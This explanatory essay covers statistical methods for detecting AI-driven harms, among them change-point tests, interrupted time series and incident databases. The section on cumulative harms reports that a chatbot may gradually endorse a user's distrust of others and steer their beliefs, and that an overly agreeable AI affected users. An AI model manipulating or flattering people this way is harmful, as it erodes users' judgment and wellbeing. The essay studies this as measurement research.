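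The formula for variance helps explain the result. If the variance of the daily shocks quadruples while φ stays at 0.5, total variance rises from 1.33s² to 5.3s², about the same as if φ had risen to 0.9. Guttal and colleagues conclude that the shocks had grown and that markets weren't recovering more slowly. AI could similarly let attackers launch bigger waves of fraud or propaganda. This amplification would raise variance even if society recovered as quickly as before, so an alarm based on variance alone would falsely signal an approaching tipping point.

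### Finding a break afterwards

Change-point detection tests whether the average or trend of a series changed at some date. The analyst splits the data at every possible date, fits a separate average or trend to each side, and keeps the date that leaves the smallest errors. The improvement over a single fit to the whole series must be larger than chance would produce. Because the analyst has tried many dates, an ordinary 5% test on the best one would find a change far more than 5% of the time when there was none.

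Fraud losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. The best place to split these five growth rates is between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. But growth slowed then, and the end of the pandemic is a more likely cause than ChatGPT. If growth had sped up instead, many people would probably have blamed AI because of the same timing.

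Proverbio and colleagues found a change point in all ten beehive temperature records, nine of them in October. Five of the hives were healthy, so the most likely explanation is the time of year. With records from only the infested hives, someone could easily have taken the break as the start of the collapse. Phillips, Anand and Bauch (2020), in *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points*, apply change-point detection to warning indicators in simulations of vaccine refusal. This gives an alarm a definite date, but real data would also require a comparison with unaffected cases.

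An interrupted time series starts from a date that the analyst has chosen in advance for some outside reason. A common version is

y(t) = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + noise,

where y is the harm, T is the date of the event, and D is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The earlier level and trend are a and b. The sudden jump is c, and d is the change in the trend. If an office received 100 complaints a month, rising by two a month, and the analysis gave c = 30 and d = 5, complaints jumped by 30 at the event and then rose by seven a month.

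Both methods can show that something changed, but linking the change to AI takes more evidence. The series has to begin long before the event, and the counting method has to stay the same throughout. The 17-fold rise in phishing complaints from older Americans would register as a large break, though it probably reflects a change in how complaints were filed or classified. The analyst also has to rule out the effects of other events at about the same time. ChatGPT's release is a poor date to test for most harms because criminals adopted it gradually, and a gradual change in trend is much harder to separate from the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

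The best remedy is a comparison group that AI affected less. Before AI, for example, criminals could write good English, but few could write fluent Finnish. If phishing reports rose by 80% in Finland and 20% in Britain, a general increase in online crime wouldn't explain the difference. A new payment app in Finland might, so researchers would want to see the same pattern in several small languages, and ideally a larger rise in those where AI had improved most.

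Sudden restrictions may be more informative than releases. X limited Grok's image editing within days, and AI companies sometimes close the accounts of an entire scam operation. If the harm falls at once, compared with similar harms that didn't depend on that tool, AI was probably causing part of it. Researchers can also use these restrictions to test for hysteresis. However, criminals may switch to another model, which would hide AI's effect.

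### Harms that build up over many conversations

All these methods rely on counting events, but some harms may never produce a countable event. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked the replies one by one would pass them all. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot may keep endorsing the same view, learn which explanations the person accepts and make alternatives harder to consider.

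Suppose each day's conversation moves a belief by 0.3 points out of 100, far too little to detect by testing single replies. The total shift settles at 3 points if a tenth of it fades each day, and at 30 if only a hundredth does. Researchers can learn almost nothing about which total to expect from a test of one conversation, because the total depends on how quickly the effect fades and how often people return.

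Li and colleagues give three reasons such harms attract less attention than catastrophes. No single event makes them visible. Their causes are hard to separate, since a person who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it because they were already isolated. And researchers have to decide what counts as harm, over what period and compared with what. Li and colleagues borrow the idea from research on social media, where what people see affects what they choose to see next, but they don't claim that chatbots have the same effects.

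One proposal is to follow people for longer, measuring them before they start using a chatbot and at intervals afterwards. Where possible, researchers would randomly vary one feature, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier sessions, and keep the rest the same. They would record separately what the chatbot did, how people used it and what happened to them, and check whether any group did badly even if the average showed no harm. Simulated users could help find suspicious patterns, but only studies of real people can show whether anyone comes to harm.

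The studies cited in the proposal have mixed results. In one, three weeks of conversation with an overly agreeable AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives. In another, a four-week randomised trial, the type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference. Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so unhappier people may have used it more. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is close to what the proposal calls for and found no clear cumulative effect on political opinions, though the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. The hypothesis is plausible and testable, but there is little evidence so far that the effects are large.

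Long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence required should depend on the product, so a company selling a permanent personal adviser would have to provide more than one selling a tool for a single task. Privacy seems a harder problem, because detecting a pattern across months of conversation requires someone to keep and examine those conversations, and that record could help a manipulator. Li and colleagues recommend collecting little data, asking for consent and deleting data early, but these measures make slow changes harder to detect.

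### Incident databases

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. A rising count is tempting evidence of a threshold, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it mixes three things:

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share of harm reported.

If recorded incidents triple from 100 to 300 while use doubles and the share of cases reported rises from 10% to 15%, actual harm has doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 cases and harm per use hasn't changed.

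The size of a measured increase also depends on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some entries described large groups, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. When cases were counted instead of entries, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Neither increase is a usable estimate of how much the harm grew.

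News-based incident databases are also selective. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, cautions that they miss whatever the media don't report and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that they over-represent sudden and alarming events. Growing dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event for journalists to report. The databases are therefore least reliable for accumulative risk, and a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that harm isn't accumulating.

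Better reporting rules would help, though even aviation has gaps. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) reports that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. News coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became rarer, so someone relying on headlines could have thought flying was getting more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues found that mandatory reporting for AI was still narrow in May 2026. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and California's cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a few developers.

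*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers pool their records in a shared database. It also proposes compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous channel for lesser ones, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Insurers have a financial reason to check that a loss is real, which makes their records more trustworthy than news reports. But these records cover only insured losses, and most people who lose savings to a scam have no policy that covers it.

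Dividing harm by use clearly improves judgments of whether a product is becoming safer, but it is less suitable for finding a harm threshold. Mengesha and colleagues would class a harm as "mitigating" if use grows while harm per use falls. Yet if use grows fivefold and harm per use halves, total harm is still two and a half times as large, and a fraud team has to handle the total. The method recommends continued monitoring in such cases, but an institution near its capacity would need the total as well as the rate.

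When no usable data series exists, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends that assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each perhaps ten times the last, and write down their assumptions. These bands avoid false precision and are good enough to rank risks, but they can't locate a threshold. A harm that grew from 12,000 cases a year to 90,000 would stay in the band from 10,000 to 100,000, even if the police could handle only 50,000.
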